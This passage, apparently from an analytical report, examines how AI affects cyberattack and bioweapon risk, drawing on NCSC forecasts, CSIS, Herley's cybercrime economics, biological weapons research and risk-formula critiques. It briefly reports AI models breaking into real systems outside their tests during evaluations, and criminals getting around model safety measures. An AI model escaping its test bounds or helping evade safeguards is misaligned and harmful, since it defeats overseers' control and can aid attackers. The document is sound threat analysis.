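By the second forecast, the agency's main concern had moved from deceiving people to finding flaws in software. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI help with finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. A year earlier, the agency had expected this work to keep relying on human experts and any limited gains to go to attackers who were already capable.

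The NCSC still thought it highly likely that attackers would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. The one exception was that organisations were connecting AI systems to their own networks, and the agency was almost certain that attackers would exploit these systems as an additional way in. This way in is new because of what the victims install, whatever tools the attackers use.

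The new emphasis on software flaws was right. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By November, big technology suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

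The agency also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, because skilled people would still be needed. That judgement is harder to assess. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most of them used basic means such as exposed login details. These break-ins were less advanced than the attacks in the forecast, but they suggest that the three in ten chance it gave such attacks was worth taking seriously.

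### Autumn 2026: the same goals, pursued faster

The third forecast, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, runs to 2028 and accompanied the agency's Annual Review in November 2026. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* that the NCSC still thinks AI will mostly help attackers carry out familiar techniques faster and more widely, not run whole attacks by itself. The agency considers it highly likely that Russia, China and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028.

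It also says it is highly likely that, by the same date, attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data or systems and demand payment. This forecast is better than "volume will increase" because events could clearly prove it wrong, although investigators would have to establish that AI powered the malware.

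In the Annual Review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors", but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On the probability yardstick, "unlikely" leaves about a 30% chance that AI does fundamentally change what attackers want. The agency may have used the word more loosely in a review for general readers. Even so, it expressed less confidence that goals would stay the same than that speed would increase, so an analyst who holds intent constant is assuming something the NCSC itself doubts to some extent.

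Horne applied the same division to China. In a speech quoted in *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (The Straits Times, 2026), he said China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned to use AI" against critical infrastructure. In his account, AI affects what China can do, and he judges its intent separately.

The agency's incident records fit the claim that attack methods have changed little, but the categories they use are so broad that they would hide a good deal of novelty. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting internet-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. If an AI system found an unknown flaw in a company's website and broke in through it, the incident would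 still count as exploiting an internet-facing application.

Horne also warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit old weaknesses at a much larger scale. When he spoke, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). On 1 December, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in response to new results from automated attack tests. Its forecast to 2028 may therefore need revising sooner than its earlier forecasts did.

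### The CSIS case: execution, not invention

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the argument more pointedly after the Mythos announcement. Its *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes AI's effect on cybercrime as "a change in timelines, not in type". Ransomware, deception and stolen passwords are all older than AI, but each attack now takes less of an operator's time.

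CSIS cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025, and adds that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. The figure is weaker evidence of growth than it looks, because a gang that makes 50 attacks a year and starts using AI may add all 50 to the count without attacking more often.

CSIS, again drawing on CrowdStrike, expects attackers of middling skill to gain the most. Its examples are North Korea and the ransomware group Akira, which has hit more than 250 organisations. Such groups know enough to check and correct an AI model's output, but lacked the staff to work at the speed and scale that AI allows. The most capable states already had most of what AI offers. When the Russian group known as Fancy Bear built a language model into its malware, CrowdStrike saw no meaningful increase in effectiveness. Beginners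 gain less because AI-written code often contains mistakes that they cannot recognise.

AI has increased the scale of an old fraud in which North Korean operatives take remote jobs at Western technology firms under false identities. The operatives use AI to alter photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews and help with the programming work. This lets each operative commit the fraud several times over, and some hold three or four jobs at once.

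In 2024 the NCSC rated this middle group's likely gain in making malware and other tools as minimal, below that of novices. Part of the difference comes from how the gains were measured. The NCSC rated the novices' gains "from a low base", and a large gain from a low base can still add few successful attacks.

### More attempts in the loss formula

The simplest form of the view is that AI raises the number of attempts per attacker in the loss formula and leaves the other three factors roughly unchanged. In the earlier example, 100 groups make 10 attempts each. If AI cuts the work per attempt by 60%, each group can make 25 attempts with the same staff.

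| Case | Attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | $1 million | $20 million |
| Only attempts rise | 2,500 | 2% | $1 million | $50 million |
| The extra attempts succeed half as often | 2,500 | 1.4% | $1 million | $35 million |
| Success and damage also rise by a fifth | 2,500 | 2.4% | $1.2 million | $72 million |

The second row shows the view in its pure form, with 2.5 times the attempts causing 2.5 times the loss. Risk rises more slowly if the groups were already choosing the best victims and have to use the extra attempts on worse ones. The last row is closer to the NCSC's forecast, because the agency expected impact to rise along with volume. Gains of a fifth are enough to turn a 2.5-fold increase into a 3.6-fold one.

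Even if AI improves "execution, not invention," the success rate of attacks may also change. Phishing is an old method, but CSIS itself cites a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-written phishing emails as on traditional ones. If the later steps of the attack work as often as before, a 2% chance of success becomes 9%, and the yearly loss rises from $20 million to $90 million without any more attempts. The real effect is probably smaller, since email filters and second login checks stop many attacks after the click, but it could still be larger than the effect of a higher volume of attacks.

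### When defenders cannot patch in time

The main reply to this view is that speed can also raise the success rate of attacks. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers learn that the flaw exists and can exploit it on every system whose owner has not yet installed the fix.

Suppose a company takes 14 days to install fixes. If attackers need 40 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, the company is safe, and it stays safe if AI cuts that to 20. If AI cuts it to 10, the company is exposed for four days, and if attackers need only one day, it is exposed for 13. The flaw and the method stay the same, but the attack becomes feasible. An analyst who saw only the cut from 40 days to 20 would conclude that speed hardly matters.

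The NCSC said that by May 2025 the time between a flaw's announcement and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and the agency was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. CSIS reports that attackers now start scanning for vulnerable systems within minutes of an announcement. They still need working code to exploit the systems they find, but in tests Mythos developed such code 72.4% of the time.

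Volume can have a similar threshold. An IT team that can test and install 100 fixes a month keeps up easily when 80 arrive. If AI helps researchers find more flaws and 120 arrive, the team falls 20 further behind every month and has 240 outstanding after a year. Few organisations need every fix, but the number of fixes is growing quickly. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in autumn 2026.

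Defenders can use AI too, and in 2024 the NCSC expected this to offset some of the harm. But David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, has since said, as quoted by Martin, that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He explains that an attacker's software can detect whether an attack worked and try again if it did not. Defenders often have no such clear signal, and a bad fix can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each step and take responsibility for it.

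The NCSC's Annual Review is more optimistic, arguing that defenders keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, provided they invest in doing so. Some of the best defences don't depend on patching flaws before attackers exploit them. CSIS recommends dividing networks into separate sections and limiting what each account can reach, so that an attacker who exploits one flaw still has several steps to complete.

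In 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. Suppose half of the 2,500 attempts in the example target organisations that keep pace, where 2% still succeed, and half target organisations that cannot patch in time, where 10% now succeed. The attackers would have 150 successes instead of 50. The yearly loss would be $150 million, three times what the rise in volume alone implies, even if the NCSC is right about both goals and methods.

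## The view that limits other than skill hold the harm down

Several researchers who study cybercrime and weapons programmes accept that AI can make people more capable, but they doubt that a lack of skill was holding most attackers back. If they are right, large gains in skill bring smaller gains in harm, because attackers still run short of profitable victims, laboratory experience, materials or partners they can trust.

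### How a bottleneck limits the gain

The earlier eight-step attack had no bottleneck, because AI improved every step equally. Suppose instead that seven steps succeed 70% of the time, the eighth succeeds 5% of the time, and AI may or may not help with the eighth.

| Case | Seven easier steps | Eighth step | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 70% each | 5% | 0.41% |
| AI doubles only the eighth | 70% each | 10% | 0.82% |
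| AI makes the seven certain | 100% each | 5% | 5% |
| AI does both | 100% each | 10% | 10% |

If an AI tool makes the first seven steps certain to succeed, the attack's overall chance of success rises about twelvefold, from 0.4% to 5%. It can't rise further until something improves the eighth step, which works only 5% of the time. If the eighth step always worked, the same help would raise the overall chance from 8.2% to 100%, which is also about twelvefold. The eighth step therefore limits the overall chance of success but not the proportional gain. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker limited by that step would go from about 4 successes to 50. An analyst who dismissed the AI tool because 95% of attacks still failed would overlook about 46 additional victims.

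Working hours add up instead of multiplying, so the limit works differently. If an attack takes 100 hours and AI does 80 of them instantly, people still have to do the other 20, so the attack can go at most five times as fast. If AI does its share ten times faster rather than instantly, the attack takes 28 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6 times.

A fixed supply of something attackers need limits the harm more strictly than either. A gang that can launder the proceeds of only 20 thefts a month gains nothing from a tool that lets it commit 200.

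### Finding victims and getting paid

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research made the economic case in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), years before criminals had useful AI. He asked why most of the internet's two billion users escaped regular harm while ignoring most security precautions. One reason is that users far outnumbered attackers, and even with two million criminals there would have been a thousand users for each one.

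The other reason is that attacks made for money have to be profitable. The criminal must choose a victim, break in, and turn the access into cash. The average gain over all attempts, including the failures, has to exceed the average cost, which Herley calls "the principal brake on attacker effort". Mass phishing keeps the average cost low because sending a million emails costs little more than sending a thousand, but attacks that take work on each victim don't have this advantage. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), argues that such targeted attacks are profitable only if a few users are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can see which ones.

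Profitable victims are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Herley cites figures in which a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even though doctors have had decades of research and millions of cases to learn from.

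A sign that works well when profitable victims are common can be nearly useless when they are rare. If 1 person in 100 is profitable and a sign is right 90% of the time, the same sign is right about 0.9% of the time when only 1 in 100,000 is. (Herley gives 0.09%, using an approximation that is accurate only for low probabilities.)

Moving money out of a bank account can be harder than breaking into it. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept the stolen money, often unwittingly, and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers, so a gang with ten mules can empty about 20 accounts whether it holds 100 stolen passwords or 10,000. Herley therefore considers mule recruitment the limiting factor in password theft, and points out that stolen bank logins reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in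 the account. An AI tool that stole passwords faster would mostly increase the number of passwords that thieves couldn't use.

This argument covers only attackers who want money, so how much the economic limit matters depends on the attacker's intent. A spy succeeds by reaching the files, and a saboteur by reaching the controls. Access that is worthless to a fraudster may therefore be all that a hostile state needs.

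Criminals have also found ways to avoid the mule problem, such as ransomware. Herley mentioned ransomware in one sentence as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. Eleven years later, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues described it in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) as one of the most popular ways to make money from a break-in. It works on any machine that holds data, earns a lot per victim, and has ready-made tools for collecting the ransom.

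Carlini and colleagues think AI will loosen the economic limits further. They use a simple model:

Value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

Suppose each user of a program is worth $1 to an attacker. A flaw in a program with 10 million users brings in $10 million, so an attacker profits even if finding and exploiting it costs $1 million. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users brings in $10,000, so no profit-seeking criminal will spend $50,000 to find and exploit it. If AI cuts that cost to $5,000, the attacker makes $5,000 instead of losing $40,000. Rarely used programs were safe because they were not worth attacking, and many of them are poorly protected.

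AI could also make it cheaper to tailor attacks to each victim. Attackers have had to choose between working hard on one valuable target and using the same crude attack on millions. A language model can read each victim's files and look for whatever that person would pay most to protect. When Carlini and colleagues tried models on half a million emails from the energy company Enron, they found twice as many passwords as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms. The models cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the scanner. By the paper's estimate, the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

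Herley's point applies here too, because a password that nobody can turn into cash is not worth 40 cents. Models that sort through stolen data help attackers choose victims, but they do not recruit money mules. Blackmail needs no mules because the victim pays the attacker directly, and it is the first use of AI that Carlini and colleagues examine.

### Laboratory experience

Practical experience may be the scarce input in biology. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, drew on the former US and Soviet programmes and on smaller ones, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Gathering the necessary information and experts did not guarantee success, because results also depended on how a programme organised and managed its work. Secrecy made this harder by restricting what people could learn from one another.

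Much of what they had to learn was *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and cannot fully put into words. An experienced biologist, for instance, can see that a cell culture is doing well without being able to say how. Ouagrham-Gormley's more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives the example of a Soviet anthrax weapon. The institute that designed it sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments.

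Even talented scientists needed years to learn weapons work. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute whose leading virologists spent its first five years learning this work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. Former American weapons scientists told her that they had needed about two decades. Some of the scientists she interviewed first said that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked them to go through the process stage by stage, they kept adding things the terrorists would have to know, and became less sure.

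Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI makes much difference here. Even a very good model provides only instructions, which the Soviet factory also had. A beginner cannot tell when the model has made a mistake, and even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions. Some know-how belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and disappears when the team breaks up. Making the organism is also only the first of several stages in producing a weapon, each requiring its own skills, so a tool that helps with that stage may leave the project almost as difficult as before.

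The evidence on the other side comes mainly from written and computer-based tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and concludes that AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found large gains for beginners on computer-based tasks, and suggests that AI may be lowering the barrier that Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

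The disagreement is partly about what counts as tacit knowledge. If an expert can write down the answer to a troubleshooting question, a model can learn it, and these results show that models have learned a great deal of what experts rarely publish. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that this is only the part of tacit knowledge that people can put into words. Neither a multiple-choice test nor a planning exercise can measure the rest, and trials in real laboratories are a better test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, states that its trial with novices does not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill, or access to materials and equipment.

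The historical cases have a weakness too. The Soviet and American programmes wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, so their production difficulties are weaker evidence about someone who hopes to start an epidemic with an organism that spreads by itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites an analysis according to which the barrier of tacit knowledge is overstated. Still, the five years at the Kazakh factory are hard to explain if good instructions are nearly enough.

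### Running a criminal business

The most direct evidence that criminals do not lack skill comes from their conversations. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Their AI-related search terms matched 97,895 discussions started between November 2022 and December 2025, and they analysed about 3,200 of these by hand. They later added a smaller sample running to 10 July 2026.

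Beginners got little from AI coding tools and did better with the ready-made scripts that criminals already sell or give away. More skilled users saved some time on ordinary programming, much as legitimate programmers do. Hughes and colleagues conclude that coding was "not a rate limiting step". Since the 2000s, criminals have been able to rent hacked computers, attack tools and technical support from specialists, so gangs without programmers could already buy what AI now offers them more cheaply.

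The forum members lack a business that makes money. From 2024, those who ran websites for advertising income complained of falling earnings, which they blamed on chatbots and Google's AI summaries for answering people's questions without sending them to the sites. Many used AI to fill more sites with text, hoping to make up for the lower income from each one. Romance fraudsters complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead of to them. From January 2026, many members adopted Anthropic's Claude for programming, and a new kind of post became common in which someone announces finished software and then complains that they cannot make money from it. In one typical discussion of personal finances, members mentioned doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

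Trust is also scarce. A criminal business has no courts to enforce its contracts and no banks or investors to fund it through a bad year, and forum members routinely cheat one another. In 2026, many offered to resell Claude accounts they did not have. Newcomers also learn the trade from other people, and they value the company, which a chatbot does not replace, as much as the information.

Police make this harder by arresting skilled people and deterring others. The models' safety measures add to the difficulty. After 2024, members complained that methods for getting around them usually stopped working within a week. A patient attacker can keep finding new methods, but Hughes and colleagues think the extra effort has helped keep AI-enabled crime from growing. State attackers have fewer of these problems. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists attackers'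 illegitimacy among nine advantages for defenders, but notes that states can claim legitimate use of offensive cyber operations.

The Cambridge study covers forums that anyone can join, so it largely misses invitation-only groups, organised crime and governments. People with a profitable method may also keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that successful techniques have usually led to a trade in tools and guides, and that they found hardly any such trade for AI-driven attacks. This is good evidence that amateurs had not made a breakthrough, but weaker evidence about gangs that earn more by attacking than by selling advice. The sample also ends two months before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has reported since September 2026.

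### Testing the expensive steps

If a few difficult steps hold attackers back, AI models should be tested on those steps. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method for this, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They call a stage a "bottleneck" if attackers face significant hurdles there, whether or not AI helps with it. They see the main danger as a sharp drop in the resources such a stage requires, for example when a model takes hours to search for an unknown software flaw and experts used to take months.

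The method has four stages:

1. Collect representative attacks. The team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat analysts, and chose seven typical patterns.
2. Estimate what each step of an attack costs people in time, labour and specialist knowledge, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Then ask which of these costs AI could cut sharply.
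3. Build tests for the expensive steps, under realistic conditions, that measure how much a model saves.
4. Run the tests and combine the savings into one score, which can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

A model that writes excellent phishing emails would score poorly on this approach if such emails were already easy to write. A modest improvement on a hard step would count for more. Progress on the easier steps makes each later gain at the bottleneck more valuable to the attacker. In the eight-step attack, doubling the 5% step's chance of success adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance while the other steps are hard, and 5 points once they are certain to succeed.

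Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges. It solved 12, but none of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection, solving 40% of those challenges, and worst at exploiting software flaws, solving about 6%. These results, from early 2025, are now out of date. Just over a year later, Anthropic's Mythos developed working exploits in most of its tests. The two sets of tests are not comparable, but exploiting software flaws, which had looked like the hardest step for a model, was no longer much of an obstacle.

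The framework doesn't cover how attackers get paid, which is where Herley's argument is strongest. Its model of an attack ends when the intruder achieves an objective inside the network, such as copying or encrypting data, and none of the sample challenges tests whether the attacker can collect any money. An AI model could do well on all 50 challenges even if the criminals using it had no money mules to move the proceeds.

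Irregular's *Offense at Scale* (2026) argues that the cost of expert work is already falling. It says security teams have relied on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, because the few people with that skill have more valuable targets. If AI does the specialist work, those experts no longer have to be so selective. AI can lower the cost without carrying out the whole attack, by speeding up the hardest steps while a person directs the operation.

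Irregular sells AI security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about this. Its main example is a difficult cryptography task from its own tests, of a kind that until recently separated leading models from experts. That supports the claim about skill, but the article has no figures for the cost of an attack before or now. It also has little on what an intruder would gain from the 50-person company. Cheaper attacks make smaller victims worthwhile only if the attacker can profit from attacking them, and Herley's argument suggests that many will remain unprofitable.

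### Bottlenecks that move

The best objection to this view is that today's bottleneck may not last. In the working-hours example, the fivefold limit holds only while people have to do the remaining 20 hours. If AI agents take over 10 of those hours, the attack goes at ten times its original speed, and if they take over 19, it goes at a hundred times. Small errors in estimating what only people can do therefore lead to very large errors in estimating the limit.

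Agents already do some of the work once thought to need people, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Among the ordinary criminals in the Cambridge study, agents mostly took over dull administration and the running of fake accounts. Hughes and colleagues regard administration as one of the main obstacles to expanding a criminal business. In their extreme scenario, a "crime-gang-in-a-box", software does the work of a whole gang, though they had seen only hints of this by mid-2026. Automation could ease shortages of both labour and trust, because such a gang would have fewer members to pay and fewer who might cheat the others or talk to the police.

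Software cannot overcome other limits so easily. An agent can explain a laboratory technique, but it cannot give the user hands-on practice or make a supplier ship a restricted product. It can write to a thousand potential money mules, but the bank can still reverse the transfers. Defenders can make these steps harder. Herley suggests creating fake bank accounts that look worth robbing, so that thieves waste effort on them. Ouagrham-Gormley recommends inspections and stronger export controls. Export controls force a secret weapons programme to combine equipment from different sources that may not work together. Inspections can make the programme stop work or move its equipment even if the inspectors find nothing.

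## The view that intent and capability should not be multiplied

Attackers of every kind react to the people trying to stop them. Those running a secret weapons programme, for example, may stop work when they expect inspectors. A formula that multiplies intent by capability has no term for this reaction. Some analysts of terrorism would replace the formula with a model of how the attacker decides. AI developers mostly assume instead that a willing attacker exists, and monitor only what their models can do.

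### Traits that occur together

The simplest problem with multiplying intent by capability is that it treats them as unrelated. Suppose half of 100 armed groups are willing to carry out an attack and half are able to. Multiplying the two shares gives 25%, but the share of groups that are both willing and able could be anything from 0 to 50%.

| How the traits are related | Both | Willing only | Able only | Neither |
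|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same group | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Always in the same group | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If half of groups are willing to attack and half are able to, the share that is both is 25% + 25% × r, where r is the correlation between the two traits, from −1 to 1. Multiplying the two shares can be wrong by a larger factor when the traits are rare. If 1% of groups are willing and 1% are able, the product is 0.01%, but the true share could be as high as 1%, a hundred times as much.

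Multiplying intent by capability can also rank threats in the wrong order when the two are correlated. Suppose that half the groups in one region are willing to attack and half are able to, while in another region both figures are 60%. The products are 25% and 36%, so the second region looks worse. But if the willing groups in the first region are also the able ones, and the two traits overlap as little as possible in the second, the shares of groups that are both willing and able are 50% and 20%.

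In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argued that this formula, which the US Department of Homeland Security used, ignores correlations among its three terms. Cox also objected that the terms are subjective and ambiguous, that the calculated risks cannot be added across targets, and that a defender cannot use the scores to work out how best to divide a budget.

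An analyst can allow for correlations by using conditional probabilities, as RAND's version of the formula does. But these probabilities are hard to find because attackers' decisions affect them.

Suppose a building's guards are alert nine days in ten, when an attack has a 10% chance of success, and distracted on the tenth, when it has a 90% chance. The average chance, 18%, is correct for someone who attacks on a random day, but someone who waits until the guards are distracted has a 90% chance. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses an attacker's patience to show that an attempted attack's chance of success depends on how the attacker decides when to attack, which the formula leaves out.

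### Attackers who find things out

Brown and Cox were responding to Ezell and four colleagues, who had published a defence of the formula in 2010. Brown and Cox quote them as calling expected damage "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, so estimating the chance of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the chance of a natural disaster or an engineering failure.

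Brown and Cox reply that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, may learn what the defender thinks. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the ranking skips the top two, which the defender may be ready for, and the bottom two, which look too unlikely to work, and carries out the middle one. The two attacks the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might attempt whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed. Any ranking, even a random one, would then come true.

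Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The attacker can try only one and picks whichever seems more likely to work. The defender can spend the whole budget on defending against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from either to 200,000. Plan B has the higher risk under the formula, so the defender spends the whole budget on it.

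That is the right choice if the attacker knows no more than the defender. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker tries A, which the defender has left unprotected. The expected deaths below follow from Brown and Cox's figures. The last row uses their assumption that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.

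| What the attacker can check in advance | Chance of an attack | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, budget all on B | Expected deaths, budget split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 100% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 72% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can check should split the budget, because that lowers the worst result from 342,000 deaths to 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation, when the defender can list the possible sets of attack probabilities but has no good reason to choose one.

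By their own numbers, the chance of an attack is lowest in the last case, because the attacker sometimes finds that neither plan will work and gives up. They also write that the defender's risk is lowest then, but the chance of a successful attack is 72%, higher than when the attacker knew nothing. This matters for AI because the NCSC expected it to help every group of attackers with reconnaissance. Better-informed attackers might make fewer attempts and still do more harm, in which case an analyst who counted only attempts would think the threat had fallen.

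Past records can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent a history of 2,111 attacks in which the defender sees only the bottom row of this table:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender concludes that type A is more dangerous and strengthens defences against it. But type B works about twice as often for both kinds of attacker. It looks less dangerous in the totals only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If everyone switches to type B, the defender expects about 230 successes in the next 2,111 attacks, down from 615, but at the success rates in the table there would be about 1,030.

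AI could make a method's past success rate misleading even if the defences don't change, because that rate partly reflects who used the method. The old rate no longer applies if AI brings skilled attackers to a method that mostly beginners used before, or gives beginners some of the experts' skill.

### Ezell's reply

The journal also printed a letter from Ezell, which Brown and Cox (2011) quote and answer in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell's first point was that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. Brown and Cox respond that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. In the invented history, a defender who has never heard of the elite group will protect the wrong thing, however carefully he considers the attackers' point of view.

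Ezell also complained that "simple toy examples" did not show that the critics' own methods would work on real terrorism. Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample disproves a general claim. That is logically correct, but invented examples cannot show how often the formula goes wrong in practice, and a "first-order indicator" can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

The third dispute was about whether experts can predict attacks at all. Brown and Cox cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they read as showing that expert forecasts of political events tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military system for predicting crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that system, which found that very simple models came close to those scores, partly by assuming that existing conditions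 would continue. A model that assumes this misses the start and end of every conflict, and would also miss a change in attackers' behaviour caused by AI.

Brown and Cox are less convincing about the alternative. They write, "Better risk analysis is easy," but their methods also need estimates of what attackers want, know and can afford. Robust optimisation can work with a range instead of a single figure, but someone still has to decide how wide it should be.

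### Predicting the attacker's best response

Cox had suggested a two-level model as a replacement in 2008. For each possible defence, the analyst works out the attacker's best response and how much damage it would do. The defender then chooses the defence for which that damage is smallest. The probability of attack comes out of the calculation instead of being supplied by an expert at the start.

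Suppose thieves could gain $10 million by breaking into a company's payroll system or $8 million by breaking into its customer database, and the company would lose whatever they gain. Each attack has a 50% chance of success. The company can afford to cut that chance to 10% for one system or to 25% for both. The thieves choose the attack with the larger expected gain, but only carry it out if that gain exceeds the attack's cost.

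| Defence | Expected gain, payroll | Expected gain, database | Thieves' choice if an attack costs $3 million | Thieves' choice if it costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $4 million | Payroll | Payroll |
| Protect payroll | $1 million | $4 million | Database | Database |
| Protect database | $5 million | $0.8 million | Payroll | Payroll |
| Protect both partly | $2.5 million | $2 million | No attack | Payroll |

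An analyst who treats the probabilities as fixed sees that the thieves prefer payroll, protects it, and expects the loss to fall from $5 million to $1 million. But the thieves switch to the database, and the expected loss is $4 million instead. Under the two-level model, the better choice is to protect both systems partly, because neither attack is then worth $3 million.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of an attack to $2 million. Payroll becomes worth attacking again, and the company's expected loss rises from zero to $2.5 million. The thieves want money as much as before, but they are more willing to attack this company, and that willingness is part of intent. Even if the NCSC is right that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals, an analyst could still be wrong to hold intent constant.

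The effect on a whole population can be large. Suppose 1,000 groups would each make one attack a year if its expected gain exceeded what they could earn by other means, and those other earnings are spread evenly from almost nothing to $100,000. A successful attack earns $1 million. With a 2% chance of success, the expected gain is $20,000, so 200 groups attack and 4 succeed. If AI raises the chance to 4%, the expected gain is $40,000, so 400 groups attack and 16 succeed.

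Capability has doubled, but the number of successes has quadrupled. An analyst who had watched 200 of the 1,000 groups attack might have recorded intent as 20%, kept it there, and predicted 8 successes. But the 20% depended on the 2% chance of success, so it never measured intent alone. In this sense, the two terms cannot be estimated separately.

The quadrupling depends on the even spacing of what the groups could earn elsewhere. If the other 800 groups could all earn more than $40,000 elsewhere, none of them would join in and the number of successes would only double. AI might also raise what people can earn legally, which would make attacks less attractive. The model suits thieves better than people who kill out of delusion or revenge, who may not be weighing what they would gain against what they would give up at all.

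### Assuming that somebody is willing

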